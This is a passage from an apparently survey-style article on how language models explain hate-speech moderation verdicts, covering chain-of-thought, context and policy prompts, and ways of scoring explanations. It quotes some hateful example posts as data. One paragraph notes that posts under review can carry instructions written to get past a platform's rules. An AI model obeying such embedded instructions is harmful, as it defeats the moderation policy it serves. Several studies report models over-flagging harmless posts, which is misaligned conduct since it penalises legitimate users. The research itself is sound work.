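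Llama 70B did this with a harmless tweet in which a typo had turned "likes" into a slur for Jews. At the fourth step, it noted that the post didn't directly target Jews, but then claimed that the definition lists the slur as an example of antisemitism. The definition lists no slurs, but the model still called the tweet antisemitic.

A model may also write down the relevant fact and then fail to use it. In another tweet, the writer pretended to be shocked that George Soros, the Jewish billionaire, doesn't control all Jews. Llama 70B identified the irony in its second step. In its third, it concluded that the writer was using coded language to spread stereotypes, and it labelled the tweet "antisemitic".

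All eight models got both tweets wrong. Patel and colleagues examined 260 such shared errors and found that 28% involved offensive language, tone or stereotypes, and 25% involved quotations or news reports. For the "maybe ban the nazis" tweet, a version of the third step could have the model say whether the writer supports or opposes the group named, which is what GPT-3 got wrong when it answered "hateful".

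### How much the written reasons differ

Patel and colleagues also measured how much the answers varied, using 9,725 posts. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. For every pair of models, they took the median distance between answers, on a scale from 0 (very similar) to 1 (very different). A model's score is its average distance from the other seven.

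Another measure compares the answers that a single model gives for the two labels. The researchers calculated how far each answer was, on average, from a sample of 1,500 answers with the same label. They then compared these averages for the antisemitic and non-antisemitic verdicts, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

$$D = \max_d \left| F^{+}(d) - F^{-}(d) \right|$$

Here $F^{+}(d)$ is the share of "antisemitic" answers whose average distance is at most $d$, and $F^{-}(d)$ is the same share for "non-antisemitic" answers. If $D$ is 0, the answers are equally varied for both labels. $D$ doesn't measure how well the reasons fit the posts.

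In the table, "plain" means a prompt with the definition and examples, and "steps" means the same prompt with "Let's think step by step" added. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference between labels.

| Model | Distance from other models: plain | Steps | Guided | Difference between labels ($D$): plain | Steps | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
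| Llama 8B | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.06* | 0.11* | 0.00 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.03* | 0.01 | 0.03* |
| Mistral 8B | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.11* | 0.11* | 0.00 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.05* | 0.07* | 0.00 |
| Gemma 12B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.43* | 0.44* | 0.12* |
| QwQ 32B | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.04* | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama 70B | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.07* | 0.09* | 0.07* |

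With the plain prompt, the models gave similar reasons. Guided-CoT moved every model further from the others, raising the average distance from 0.14 to 0.27. Part of this increase probably comes from length and layout, since the embeddings covered the whole answer. Mistral 8B's answers, for example, grew from an average of 64 tokens to 513. A guided prompt is still better for comparing models that will write explanations, because very short answers leave little room for differences.

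The same model averaged 65 tokens with "Let's think step by step", so the phrase had almost no effect. The model wrote steps only when the phrase was separated from the surrounding text. Users of step-by-step prompts may want to check that the output contains steps.

Guided-CoT had the opposite effect within models. The difference between labels was significant for seven of the eight models with the plain prompt, but for only three with Guided-CoT. Patel and colleagues welcome this because it may reduce bias. A simpler explanation is that answers in five fixed parts look alike whatever the verdict. The values for $D$ are somewhat inconsistent, since 0.03 is significant in one place and 0.04 is not in another, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

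### Models that reason by default

Reasoning models write out steps without being prompted to. Developers train them partly by rewarding correct answers to problems that a program can check, and the models learn to work at length before replying.

It has become hard to stop language models from reasoning step by step. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) gave 29 open models maths problems and told them not to show any working under any circumstances. The models still answered at length a third of the time. To force an immediate answer, the researchers had to write the opening of the reply themselves and cut the model off after 16 tokens. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, gained 2.7 percentage points from step-by-step prompting compared with a polite request for no working, but 16.0 points compared with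 forced answers. Many published comparisons of prompts with and without steps may therefore understate how much the steps help.

Ariel and colleagues add that users can no longer switch off reasoning in the flagship models of three leading developers. These models already do what "Let's think step by step" is meant to elicit. Users can still specify in the prompt what the model should consider, as in Guided-CoT.

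OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open reasoning models for moderation. A developer supplies a policy and a text, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning. If the reasoning shows that the model has misread a rule, the developer can reword the rule without retraining the model. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can be more accurate, and that reasoning about every post on a platform takes a lot of time and computing power. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content its own similar system reviews.

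The length of the reasoning can be informative too. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, Davidson (2025) showed 1,854 people pairs of invented posts and asked which was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. When both posts contained the same slur, people took 31% longer to decide and the models' reasoning was 51% to 306% longer.

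Across types of offensive language, average human response time correlated strongly with the average length of model reasoning (0.85 to 0.93). For individual decisions, the correlation was only 0.15 to 0.19. A platform could therefore use reasoning length to learn which kinds of post are difficult, but it is a weak guide to the difficulty of any particular post.

Davidson also read summaries of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning. Replies and like counts appeared more often in the summaries when the slurs were identical. Such details could show a moderator why a case was hard to decide, if the summary reflects how the model decided.

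### When steps make the verdict worse

More reasoning often fails to improve judgements about harm, and sometimes makes them worse. *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think* (2024) reports that step-by-step prompting did not help six models recognise emotions and moral attitudes in text. *ExPO-HM* (2025), a study of hateful memes, found that models trained by standard methods to explain before deciding were mostly less accurate than models trained to decide directly. In *SoftHateBench* (2026), which tests moderation systems on hostility in polite or vague wording, the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B did worse than a smaller Gemma model. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence against reasoning.

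Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, compared prompts more directly on data from Netflix. One task was to judge whether users' queries were sensitive. A leading general-purpose model scored a macro-F1 of 0.901 when it answered directly and 0.887 when it reasoned first. A leading reasoning model scored 0.874 at its highest effort. But these differences are small, and the older Mistral-7B improved with reasoning on all four tasks in the study.

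Majority voting widened one of the gaps. When the general-purpose model judged whether generated replies were sensitive, a vote over eight runs gave 0.690 without reasoning and 0.574 with it. Voting removes errors that vary from run to run but reinforces those that most runs share.

Dong and colleagues suspect that models apply habits from mathematics to questions that require an understanding of people. In a further test, the researchers had the general-purpose model reason as each of 1,500 different personas. On one sensitivity task, its score ranged from 0.416 to 0.792 depending on the persona. The researchers could identify the best persona only by comparing its verdicts with human labels, so a moderator couldn't count on getting the top score. Still, the range suggests that the point of view taken in the reasoning steps can strongly affect the verdict.

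*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025) found that when models classified text as safe or unsafe, reasoning raised their overall accuracy but also made them more confident in their mistakes. The researchers measured this by interrupting the reasoning after each token and reading off the probability of each label. In one example, the probability a model assigned to a harmless text being unsafe rose from 9% at the start of its reasoning to 99% at the end.

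This overconfidence matters to a platform that can tolerate very few false alarms. Chegini and colleagues set the threshold so that a Llama model trained for the task would flag at most 1% of safe texts. The model then caught 40.0% of unsafe texts when it answered immediately, but only 13.8% when it reasoned first. After reasoning, it scored too many safe texts as almost certainly unsafe, so no threshold could separate them from the unsafe ones.

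Better wording recovered part of the loss. When the prompt told the reasoning model QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain, the share of unsafe texts it caught at the same false-alarm limit rose from 21.5% to 40.1% on one dataset. Answering immediately still worked better overall. Where the model allows it, a platform with a strict limit on false alarms could take the verdict from an immediate answer and then request the steps, which would explain a label that was already fixed.

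## Asking for context and supplying definitions

Researchers use the word "context" for two opposite procedures. A context-requesting prompt asks the model for the background of a text, without naming a label. A context-supplying prompt gives the model a definition, a policy or some background, and asks it to judge or explain the text using that information. If $k$ is the context and $x$ the text, the model in the first case draws $k$ from $p(k \mid x)$. In the second case, a person writes $k$, and the model draws a label $y$ from $p(y \mid x, k)$.

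A model asked for background may guess. A definition from the user gives the model the intended meaning, but the model may still misapply the definition or merely repeat its wording.

### Asking for the background of a tweet

Besides their two why-prompts, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-3, "What is the context of the tweet?" They wanted relevant details without telling the model whether the tweet was hateful.

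According to GPT-3, the "maybe ban the nazis" tweet referred to "the recent controversy surrounding Twitter's decision to ban certain users" for hateful and abusive speech, and its writer wanted Twitter to ban Nazis before worrying about people who tweet the same thing over and over.

The second sentence is a sensible reading. Because the prompt gave no label to justify, GPT-3 did not have to claim that the tweet plays down Nazism. The first sentence is much weaker. The tweet mentions no controversy and no decision by Twitter, and the prompt gave no date for judging what was recent. The event may have happened, but nothing in the tweet refers to it.

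A moderator can check a why-answer mostly by rereading the tweet, but to check this context answer, they would have to find out when the tweet appeared and what Twitter was doing at the time. The question also assumes that the model knows the context, much as "Why is this tweet hateful?" assumes that the tweet is hateful. A more careful version could read: "What would a reader need to know to understand this post? List separately what the post states, what you know about the people and terms in it, and what you are guessing. If you cannot tell what it refers to, say so."

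Wang and colleagues' participants found the context answers less persuasive on average than the why-answers, but this matters little in a text that isn't meant to argue for anything.

### Using the background to classify posts

Background can also be useful to a program. Brook and Markov (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash write background for the tweets in Latent Hatred, then gave each tweet and its background to a small classifier. They prompted Gemini to "stick to the facts", point out implicit meaning or sarcasm, explain obscure names, and add any general knowledge that would make the tweet easier to understand. The prompt didn't mention hate speech, because they didn't want the background to include a verdict on whether the tweet was hateful.

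Earlier systems looked up names from a post in a reference work, a method that performs poorly on tweets. For a tweet reporting that Trump had sought visas for at least 1,100 foreign workers, the lookup returned a definition of trumps in card games. Gemini explained the visa programme and why critics thought it was hard to reconcile with Trump's statements about American jobs.

The classifier worked on embeddings, and without any background it reached a macro-F1 of 0.72. Brook and Markov tried four ways of adding the background:

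- Attaching it to the end of the tweet and making one embedding of the whole gave 0.73.
- Making separate embeddings of the tweet and the background, and joining the two, gave 0.75.
- Inserting an embedding of the background in front of the tweet's words, inside the embedding model, gave 0.71.
- Having Gemini rewrite the tweet with the background worked into it also gave 0.71.

Two of the four methods therefore did slightly worse than using no background. The background averaged 78 tokens and the tweets 17, so the background could easily outweigh the tweets. The best method kept the two separate. The gain from using a language model was also small. An older method that took its background from ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge, scored 0.74. Asking Gemini directly whether each tweet was hate speech gave 0.70.

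Many individual classifications changed in both directions, which the average does not show. The best version missed 158 hateful posts that the classifier without background had caught, and flagged 187 harmless posts that that classifier had passed. Together these are 8% of the test posts. Some of the changes may be unrelated to the background, since two classifiers trained separately will disagree on some posts anyway.

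One of the harmless tweets warned that "this is what becoming a groyper does to your life people". Gemini explained that groypers are a far-right, white nationalist movement in the United States, and that the tweet was probably about what joining it does to someone's life and relationships. The classifier then flagged the tweet as hateful. The background was accurate, but it put a lot of language about white supremacy next to a tweet that warns people away from it.

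The opposite happened with "yes kill all christians". When Gemini's background included a remark on Christianity's long and complex history, the classifier no longer flagged the post. Brook and Markov suggest that lengthy background can make an openly hateful post look more like description. Gemini had also added that many definitions count calls for violence against religious groups as hate speech, so a prompt that names no label can still elicit something close to one.

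Models often have no access to the background that matters most. One tweet in the Latent Hatred dataset said that "berlin is the new jerusalem", because more and more Israeli Jews were moving to Germany. Annotators had labelled it a hateful stereotype. Gemini treated it as news and explained that Berlin has a relatively low cost of living and a lively cultural scene. Brook and Markov also see nothing hateful in the tweet and consider its label doubtful. But the dataset's tweets came from hate groups, and Gemini didn't have that information. General knowledge about Berlin doesn't show whether the writer was reporting a trend or complaining about it.

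Gemini also made factual mistakes. In a second experiment, on misogynous memes, it mistook Bill Cosby for a character from the sitcom *Family Matters* and so missed a joke about drugging women. The background still helped more with memes than with tweets, raising macro-F1 from 0.79 to 0.85, though Gemini scored 0.86 when it judged the memes itself.

### Asking who would write it, and when

A narrower way to ask for context is to request a likely speaker and situation. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* to study why models flag harmless comments. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the comment "Yes you are." toxic.

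Offensive words explain only some of GPT-4o's false alarms. The researchers asked it about 30,000 comments from news sites that human annotators had judged harmless. It flagged 49% of those that contained an offensive word and under 6% of the rest. But comments without such words were far more common, so they made up 1,589 of the 2,263 false alarms.

The researchers prompted a GPT model to explain why a comment it had flagged was toxic, and to describe vividly who had probably written it and in what circumstances. For "Can you read?", the model answered that the writer probably intended to "belittle or mock another person's understanding or intelligence in a condescending manner", which would fit almost any rude question. The researchers call these answers self-explanations, but the prompt supplied the label "toxic", so the model only had to justify that label.

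They then dropped the label and asked, "who is most likely to make it, and in what situation?" The answers were more specific. For "Silence would suit you better," GPT-4 Turbo described someone answering another user's argument in a heated online debate, and for a comment against "knuckle dragging hunters," an animal rights activist in a forum discussion about hunting laws.

One such scenario reveals little, so the researchers looked for patterns. For each of three models, they collected between 1,210 and 5,000 false alarms on comments of fewer than ten words, none containing an offensive term. The same model then wrote a scenario for each comment. Using embeddings, the researchers measured how similar a topic $t$, such as politics, was to the comment $x$ and to its scenario $s$. The difference is the relevance gap:

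$$g = \text{sim}(t, s) - \text{sim}(t, x)$$

A positive gap means that the model brought the topic in, or at least strengthened it. The Topic Amplification Index compares how often the gap is positive with how often it is negative, for topic $t$ and model $m$:

$$I(t,m) = P(g > 0) - P(g < 0)$$

The index is the share of scenarios that are closer to the topic than their comments, minus the share that are further away. If 80% of a model's scenarios are closer to politics than their comments and 20% are further away, the index is 0.6. It measures how often a model adds a topic, but not how much it adds.

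The highest values were for topics such as media, the internet and entertainment, but this is mostly a product of the question, which asks about online comments. The researchers therefore computed the index again for harmless comments that the model had correctly passed, and subtracted:

$$\Delta I(t,m) = I_{\text{false alarms}}(t,m) - I_{\text{correctly passed}}(t,m)$$

Debate, conspiracy and politics stood out after this subtraction. All three models added these topics more often to comments they had wrongly flagged. Differences for race were much smaller. GPT-4 Turbo raised the fewest false alarms, but its false alarms were the most strongly linked to these topics. Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers chose the topics, since they found most of them by searching the scenarios for false alarms, but that can't explain why politics stood out and healthcare hardly did.

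This correlation doesn't show that associating a comment with politics causes a model to flag it. To test this, the researchers put an opening such as "In a discussion about politics, a politician commented:" before 5,000 harmless comments and had the models rate their toxicity. The table gives the share each model flagged.

| Topic and speaker in the opening | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-3.1 8B |
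|---|---|---|---|
| Something, someone (neutral) | 0.60% | 0.98% | 5.56% |
| Workplace, a colleague | 0.74% | 1.34% | 5.02% |
| Politics, a politician | 0.86% | 1.88% | 6.16% |
| Politics, a Democrat | 0.60% | 1.36% | 5.74% |
| Politics, a Republican | 0.76% | 2.14% | 6.62% |

The politician raised the false-alarm rate for every model, and by more than the colleague did. Most of the effects are small. For GPT-4 Turbo, the politician added 13 false alarms in 5,000 comments. The largest relative change was in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which flagged more than twice as many comments when they came from a Republican as with the neutral opening.

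Wang, Yu and colleagues conclude that the framing of a topic affects the verdict. The speaker seems to matter at least as much, since three of the openings are about politics and differ only in who is talking. GPT-4 Turbo flagged no more comments with a Democrat as the speaker than with the neutral opening.

Wang, Yu and colleagues treat the scenarios as a probe of a model's tendencies, not as explanations of its verdicts. The model writes each scenario in answer to a separate prompt, and there is no evidence that the same situation influenced its decision to flag the comment. Developers can use thousands of scenarios to find associations to test, but a moderator who reads one learns only of one situation in which somebody might have written the comment.

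### Defining reclaimed slurs

The openings in that experiment supplied a simple form of context, and a few words were enough to change some verdicts. Definitions should in principle have a larger effect, because they state what the model should look for. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested definitions on reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves to express pride or affection.

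The study used 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word for gay men and the b-word for women. At least five annotators from the relevant community had judged each post, assuming that its author also belonged to that community. By majority vote, they judged about 59% of the uses to be reclaimed and the rest derogatory.

Chance and Chang tested four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard). They used Perspective API, an older toxicity scorer, as a baseline. All these systems date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

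Agreement with the annotators was low. Over all the posts, Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For the n-word, almost every system scored below zero. Some of the disagreement comes from comparing judgements of different things. WildGuard, for example, was built to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. It flagged every reclaimed post as one, and Chance and Chang counted each flag as a judgement of "derogatory".

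The basic prompt asked whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory, and why. A longer prompt defined reclaimed use as an expression of "pride, camaraderie, or in-group identity", and derogatory use as an expression of a low opinion of somebody.

The definitions clearly changed how the models wrote. Without them, the models described the b-word as affectionate or playful and connected the f-word with relationships and the LGBTQ community. They also pointed to details such as emoji and hashtags. With the definitions, the models gave much the same reasons for a "reclaimed" verdict for all three slurs, often citing "identity", "camaraderie" and "pride".

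The best evidence is the word "reclamatory", which appears in the longer prompt but not in the basic one. Chance and Chang scored words by how characteristic they were of the models' reasons. Without the definitions, "reclamatory" was never among the top words. With them, it became the most characteristic word in reasons for calling the n-word derogatory, and the second most characteristic for the other two slurs. The models were presumably writing that a use was not reclamatory, which a word count can't distinguish from writing that it was. Either way, they used the prompt's vocabulary for both verdicts. An explanation that repeats the words of a definition is therefore weak evidence that the definition determined the verdict. A moderator learns more from an explanation that also points to something in the post.

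The effect on the verdicts was mixed. F1 for detecting reclaimed use rose by at least 0.11 for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, but fell for Llama 3.1 and WildChat. WildChat also had to choose among eight descriptions of how the slur was used, such as quotation or sarcasm. Its accuracy fell from 28% to 5% when the prompt defined those descriptions, which is worse than random guessing.

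These gains don't show that the models got better at telling reclaimed uses from derogatory ones, even though the gains look substantial. ShieldGemma, which gives the probability that a text violates a given policy, mostly became more lenient when Chance and Chang added a statement to its policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. The probability fell by 0.13 on average for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the two drops were almost equal (0.15 and 0.13).

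Its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64 all the same, because reclaimed uses were the majority. A system that called every post reclaimed would have a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of

$$\frac{2 \times 0.59 \times 1}{0.59 + 1} \approx 0.74$$

without reading anything. Anyone who tests a new definition should therefore check what happens to both kinds of text, as a change in wording may simply have made the model flag less.

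The longer prompt also told the models to assume that a post's author belonged to the community. The basic prompt didn't, although the annotators had judged the posts on that assumption. Some of the improvement may come from this instruction rather than the definitions. The assumption is a problem for moderators, who often don't know whether the author belongs to the community.

### Writing a policy into the prompt

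A platform's rules contain much more than a definition. Newer moderation models that read such rules along with each post include OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and *GSPR* (2025). The *GSPR* prompt lists the policies and asks for step-by-step reasoning, then a verdict of safe or unsafe, and finally the category that fits best. Chance and Chang did not test any reasoning models of this kind.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with the safety organisation ROOST, recommends a policy prompt in four parts:

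1. instructions on what to do and how to answer;
2. short definitions of the key terms;
3. criteria for what violates the policy and what doesn't;
4. brief examples close to the boundary, from both sides.

The guide advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and recommends sending ambiguous cases to a person. Numbering the rules lets the model cite them in its answer. The guide recommends having the model decide first and "then justify briefly", in one or two sentences. Its sample answer gives a verdict, two rule numbers and a confidence level, and explains that the post compares a protected group to animals.

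Besides this short justification, the model writes longer reasoning in a separate channel before it decides. That reasoning may not be sound either. OpenAI trained its internal model of this type by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements, which makes the verdicts more accurate but only indirectly favours sound reasoning.

A prompt for the "maybe ban the nazis" tweet could read: "Rule 1: posts must not attack people over a protected characteristic. Rule 2: criticism of hate groups is allowed. The post below answers the message above it. Decide whether it breaks a rule, give the number of the rule, and quote the words it applies to. If the answer depends on facts you do not have, reply 'needs review'." Rule 2 addresses GPT-3's error of treating the tweet as playing down Nazism. The message above the tweet would show who had objected and to what, which a moderator can usually look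 up but the model would otherwise have to guess.

How much written rules help depends on the model and the rules. In a bachelor's thesis, *Tailoring In-Context Learning Techniques for Definition-Based Hate Speech Detection*, Bateni (2026) tested three small models on 3,728 short sentences written to be easy to confuse, such as "I hate immigrants" and "I don't hate immigrants". Without demonstrations, adding the dataset's definition of hate speech raised Gemma 2's macro-F1 from 75.0 to 82.5 out of 100 but barely changed the other two models' scores.

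Demonstrations similar to the sentence in question worked much better. With these demonstrations and no definition, the three models scored between 87.7 and 94.3. Adding a definition lowered every score slightly. The test probably overstates how well this method works, because most of the sentences come from templates, so a demonstration could differ from the sentence in question only in the name of the group.

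Results with current models on real posts are more encouraging. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Gemini 3.5, GPT-5.6 and Gemma 4 on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. When the prompt contained only the platform's labels with short descriptions, the models flagged far more posts than human annotators did. Adding detailed rules about what each label covers, including exceptions, roughly halved the number of posts they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%.

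Given the full policy of about 3,000 words, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60 on a random sample of 1,000 posts, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation. Only 2.7% of the posts were harmful, so the comparison rests on few cases. The researchers also did not have the instructions that Bluesky gives its human moderators, so they used detailed rules from Hive, a company whose software applies some of the labels.

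The full Bluesky policy is several times longer than the 400 to 600 tokens that OpenAI recommends based on early tests with gpt-oss-safeguard. Majumdar and colleagues didn't test that model, so their results don't contradict OpenAI's. Their comparison of the policy's parts suggests that a shorter version should prioritize the detailed rules, which helped every model, over the general principles behind them, which helped less consistently.

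A prompt can also contain past decisions instead of rules. Gemini 3.5 did almost as well (0.59) with ten typical posts for each label. But the examples included pictures, and Gemma 4 took more than six times as long with the examples as with the written policy.

Models trained on a fixed list of harms were harder to steer with a different policy. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.14 with the list it was trained on and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, while Llama 4, the general-purpose model it is based on, scored 0.44 with Bluesky's policy. Similarly, Chance and Chang had found that they couldn't steer two older systems, LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard, with definitions at all, because neither takes its policy from the prompt.

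Majumdar and colleagues also had models justify their decisions and quote the parts of the policy that supported them. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 each cited only about half of the 177 rules. They tended to cite the same rules when they gave a post the same label, but their citations differed much more when they disagreed. For example, Gemma 4 labelled a crude remark about Christ as intolerance because it attacked Christians, while Qwen 3.5 labelled it rude because of its language.

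In other cases, Gemma 4 flagged a post, citing the definition of rudeness, and Qwen 3.5 passed it, citing an exception. These citations are more useful to a moderator than two paragraphs about tone because they narrow the dispute to whether the exception applies, but they don't settle it. When two of the researchers judged which model had decided better, they agreed only a little more often than chance (a kappa of 0.27). As "reclamatory" showed, a model can also quote a rule that had no influence on its decision.

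In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue that a written policy can't govern a model's decisions by itself. A platform's policy is one of several layers of instructions, and the company that built the model ranks its own instructions above the policy. The post under review can also contain instructions, and its writer may phrase them to get past the rules. The paper reports no experiment, but its argument gives platforms a reason to test a policy prompt on posts that try to manipulate the model.

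Neumann and colleagues also worry about communities whose volunteers write and enforce their own rules. If a model keeps misreading a rule, the easiest fix is to reword it until the model gets it right. A community that does this often enough may end up with rules that suit the model better than they suit its members.

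## Scoring the explanation as a text

People can rate an explanation, compare it with one that a person wrote, ask a language model to grade it, or compute a score from what it mentions. These scores are mostly based on what the explanation says, so a high score doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful. It also doesn't prove that the label is right, because a good argument for the wrong label can score well too.

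### Ratings from one to five

Wang and colleagues had participants rate GPT-3's explanations on four qualities, each from 1 (worst) to 5 (best):

- Fluency: does the explanation follow the rules of grammar and structure?
- Informativeness: does it provide new information, such as background?
- Persuasiveness: does it seem convincing?
- Soundness: does it seem valid and logical?

Fluency is the easiest quality to rate and probably the least useful. GPT-3's two short answers about the "maybe ban the nazis" tweet both averaged 4.0 for fluency, although one argued that the tweet was hateful and the other that it wasn't.

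New information raises the informativeness score whether or not it is true. The context answer about the same tweet scored 4.0, compared with 3.0 and 3.3 for the short why-answers. Much of what it added was the "recent controversy" at Twitter, which the tweet doesn't mention.

An explanation's persuasiveness, meaning its effect on the reader, is worth measuring because a persuasive explanation of the wrong label does more damage than a clumsy one. But it is a poor substitute for quality. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) compares 22 human and AI debaters. In 9,702 crowdsourced comparisons, the nine language model set-ups took the top nine places for persuasiveness. When an automated system assessed the logic of the same debates, the order changed substantially and the humans were much more competitive.

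Soundness comes closest to what a moderator needs, but it is defined only as whether an explanation seems valid. In logic, a sound argument also needs true premises, which a rater who sees only the tweet often can't check. GPT-3's step-by-step argument for "hateful" contradicted its own first step, yet it scored the same as the short argument on soundness (2.7) and higher on persuasiveness (3.0 against 2.0). Only three people rated each explanation, so these small differences could easily be due to chance.

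A rater who disagrees with the label will probably mark the argument down, so the score will reflect the rater's view of the tweet as well as the quality of the argument. Asking raters to label the tweet themselves before they see the explanation would help separate the two.

### Comparing the explanation with a human reference

It takes less work to measure how much an explanation overlaps with one that a person wrote. BLEU, which Huang and colleagues used for *Chain of Explanation*, counts shared wording. ROUGE, a similar measure, is also common. *HARM* (Vecchi, Britto and colleagues, 2026) reports that such scores correlate poorly with human judgements of explanation quality. The score may be low for a good explanation that is worded differently from the reference, and high for a bad one that copies the reference but adds "not".

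Researchers can also compare the words a model quotes with words that annotators marked, as in HateXplain. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, even models that classify HateXplain's posts very well do not score high on plausibility or faithfulness. Marked words also don't show why a post is offensive. Vecchi and colleagues point out that highlighting "ginger" doesn't explain that it can be an insult to people with red hair. Some posts have no suitable word to mark, such as the joke "Dark Humour is like a job Not everyone gets it", which relies on a stereotype about race and unemployment.

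Benign texts are harder still, because it isn't clear what an annotator should mark. Piano, Battistin and colleagues (2026) used two rules in *REMEDy*, a dataset of 6,011 requests to chatbots. They marked nothing in plainly benign requests, such as one about building a sandcastle, and treated the absence of marks as the justification. In requests that only look dangerous, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", they marked the misleading words as "harmless". The second rule provides marks to compare an explanation with, since a good explanation should mention "kill" and say why it is harmless here.

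### Language models as judges

Rating explanations by hand is slow and exposes people to a lot of abuse, so researchers increasingly ask language models to do it. In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and a Mistral model rated explanations of a program that identifies flowers. The researchers concluded that the models could assess the explanations usefully but were not ready to replace people. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome Classification* (2026) reports at best fair agreement between model judges and a legal expert, and even that figure is unreliable because it comes from only 30 documents.

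The closest large-scale evidence concerns counterspeech, or replies that challenge a hateful post. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026) had 12 open models score 1,400 human-written replies that experts had already scored. The highest agreement with the experts was a kappa of 0.19, for Qwen 2.5 72B on how coherently a reply argued. When the models compared pairs of replies, two of them agreed with each other at 0.76, but neither agreed with the experts above 0.21. Agreement among model judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

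The same experiment suggests that having a model score replies separately works better than having it compare them directly. Qwen's kappa rose from 0.25 to 0.35 when Alali and colleagues had it score each reply on its own and then compared the scores. They tested no commercial models and didn't let the models write out their reasoning, so current systems may do better.

Judges can also have a systematic preference that conflicts with the purpose of the explanation. Vecchi and colleagues had four models write three explanations for each of 30,899 posts from *Social Bias Frames*. The models wrote the first from the post alone. For the second, they also received the annotators' judgment of whether the post was offensive, and for the third they received the target group and the stereotype that annotators had written down. In a test on 200 posts, people tended to prefer the third kind, ranking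 it above the first for 60% of offensive posts and 63% of the others.

The same four models then served as judges, and on average scored the third kind above the first only 18% of the time. Ties probably explain part of this low figure. Two reward models, which developers use to score a model's answers during training, scored the third kind above the second in only 23% and 28% of cases. Explanations with the offensive content cleaned up received 37% higher rewards on average. Such a judge may score "this joke relies on a harmful stereotype" above "this joke implies that people of certain races don't have jobs", although a moderator would learn much more from the second.

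Vecchi and colleagues trained a new scorer, HARM, to correct this. It ranked the third kind above the first 87% of the time, but they had trained it to reproduce that order. People preferred the third kind only about 60% of the time, so the 87% measures how well HARM learned the intended order, not how well it matches human preferences.

A plausible explanation can also lead a judge model to accept a wrong answer. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models that accept both images and text, having them judge wrong answers with and without an explanation. Plausible explanations lowered their rejection rate by about 13 percentage points, and deliberately persuasive ones did no more harm than ordinary ones. Of the answers the judges had called "definitely incorrect", they accepted 36–39% when given a plausible explanation, compared with 10% when given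 an empty one. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions, rejecting more wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

A model judge may also be biased against benign verdicts. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini's label differed from the human label on 1,066 of 7,838 texts, and that in 748 of these cases the model labelled a text hateful when people had labelled it non-hateful. A judge with that tendency could give a good explanation of a benign verdict a low score because its own verdict differs. Anyone planning to use a model as a judge should first compare its scores with people's on explanations of both labels, including some that defend the wrong label.

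### How HateXScore works

Hu and Lee built HateXScore from fixed rules, so it doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. It has four parts, each scored between 0 and 1.

The hate-type check (HTC) is 1 if the explanation states a conclusion, such as "text is hateful", and 0 otherwise.

Quotation faithfulness (QF) concerns the words that the explanation quotes. The software blanks them out of the post and measures how far the model's estimated probability of "hateful" moves. If $p$ is the probability for the full post and $p'$ the probability without the quoted words, the change is $d = |p - p'|$, and

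$$\text{QF} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the explanation quotes nothing or the entire post} \\ d & \text{if the verdict is hateful} \\ 1 - d & \text{if the verdict is non-hateful} \end{cases}$$

Target-group identification (TGI) is 1 if the explanation names a group on a list of protected groups. The default list comes from the United Nations, but users can choose a platform's list or supply their own. When the verdict is "hateful", the software also checks that the explanation connects the group to the hateful content.

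The consistency check (CC) combines the verdict with the previous two parts, using a threshold $\tau$:
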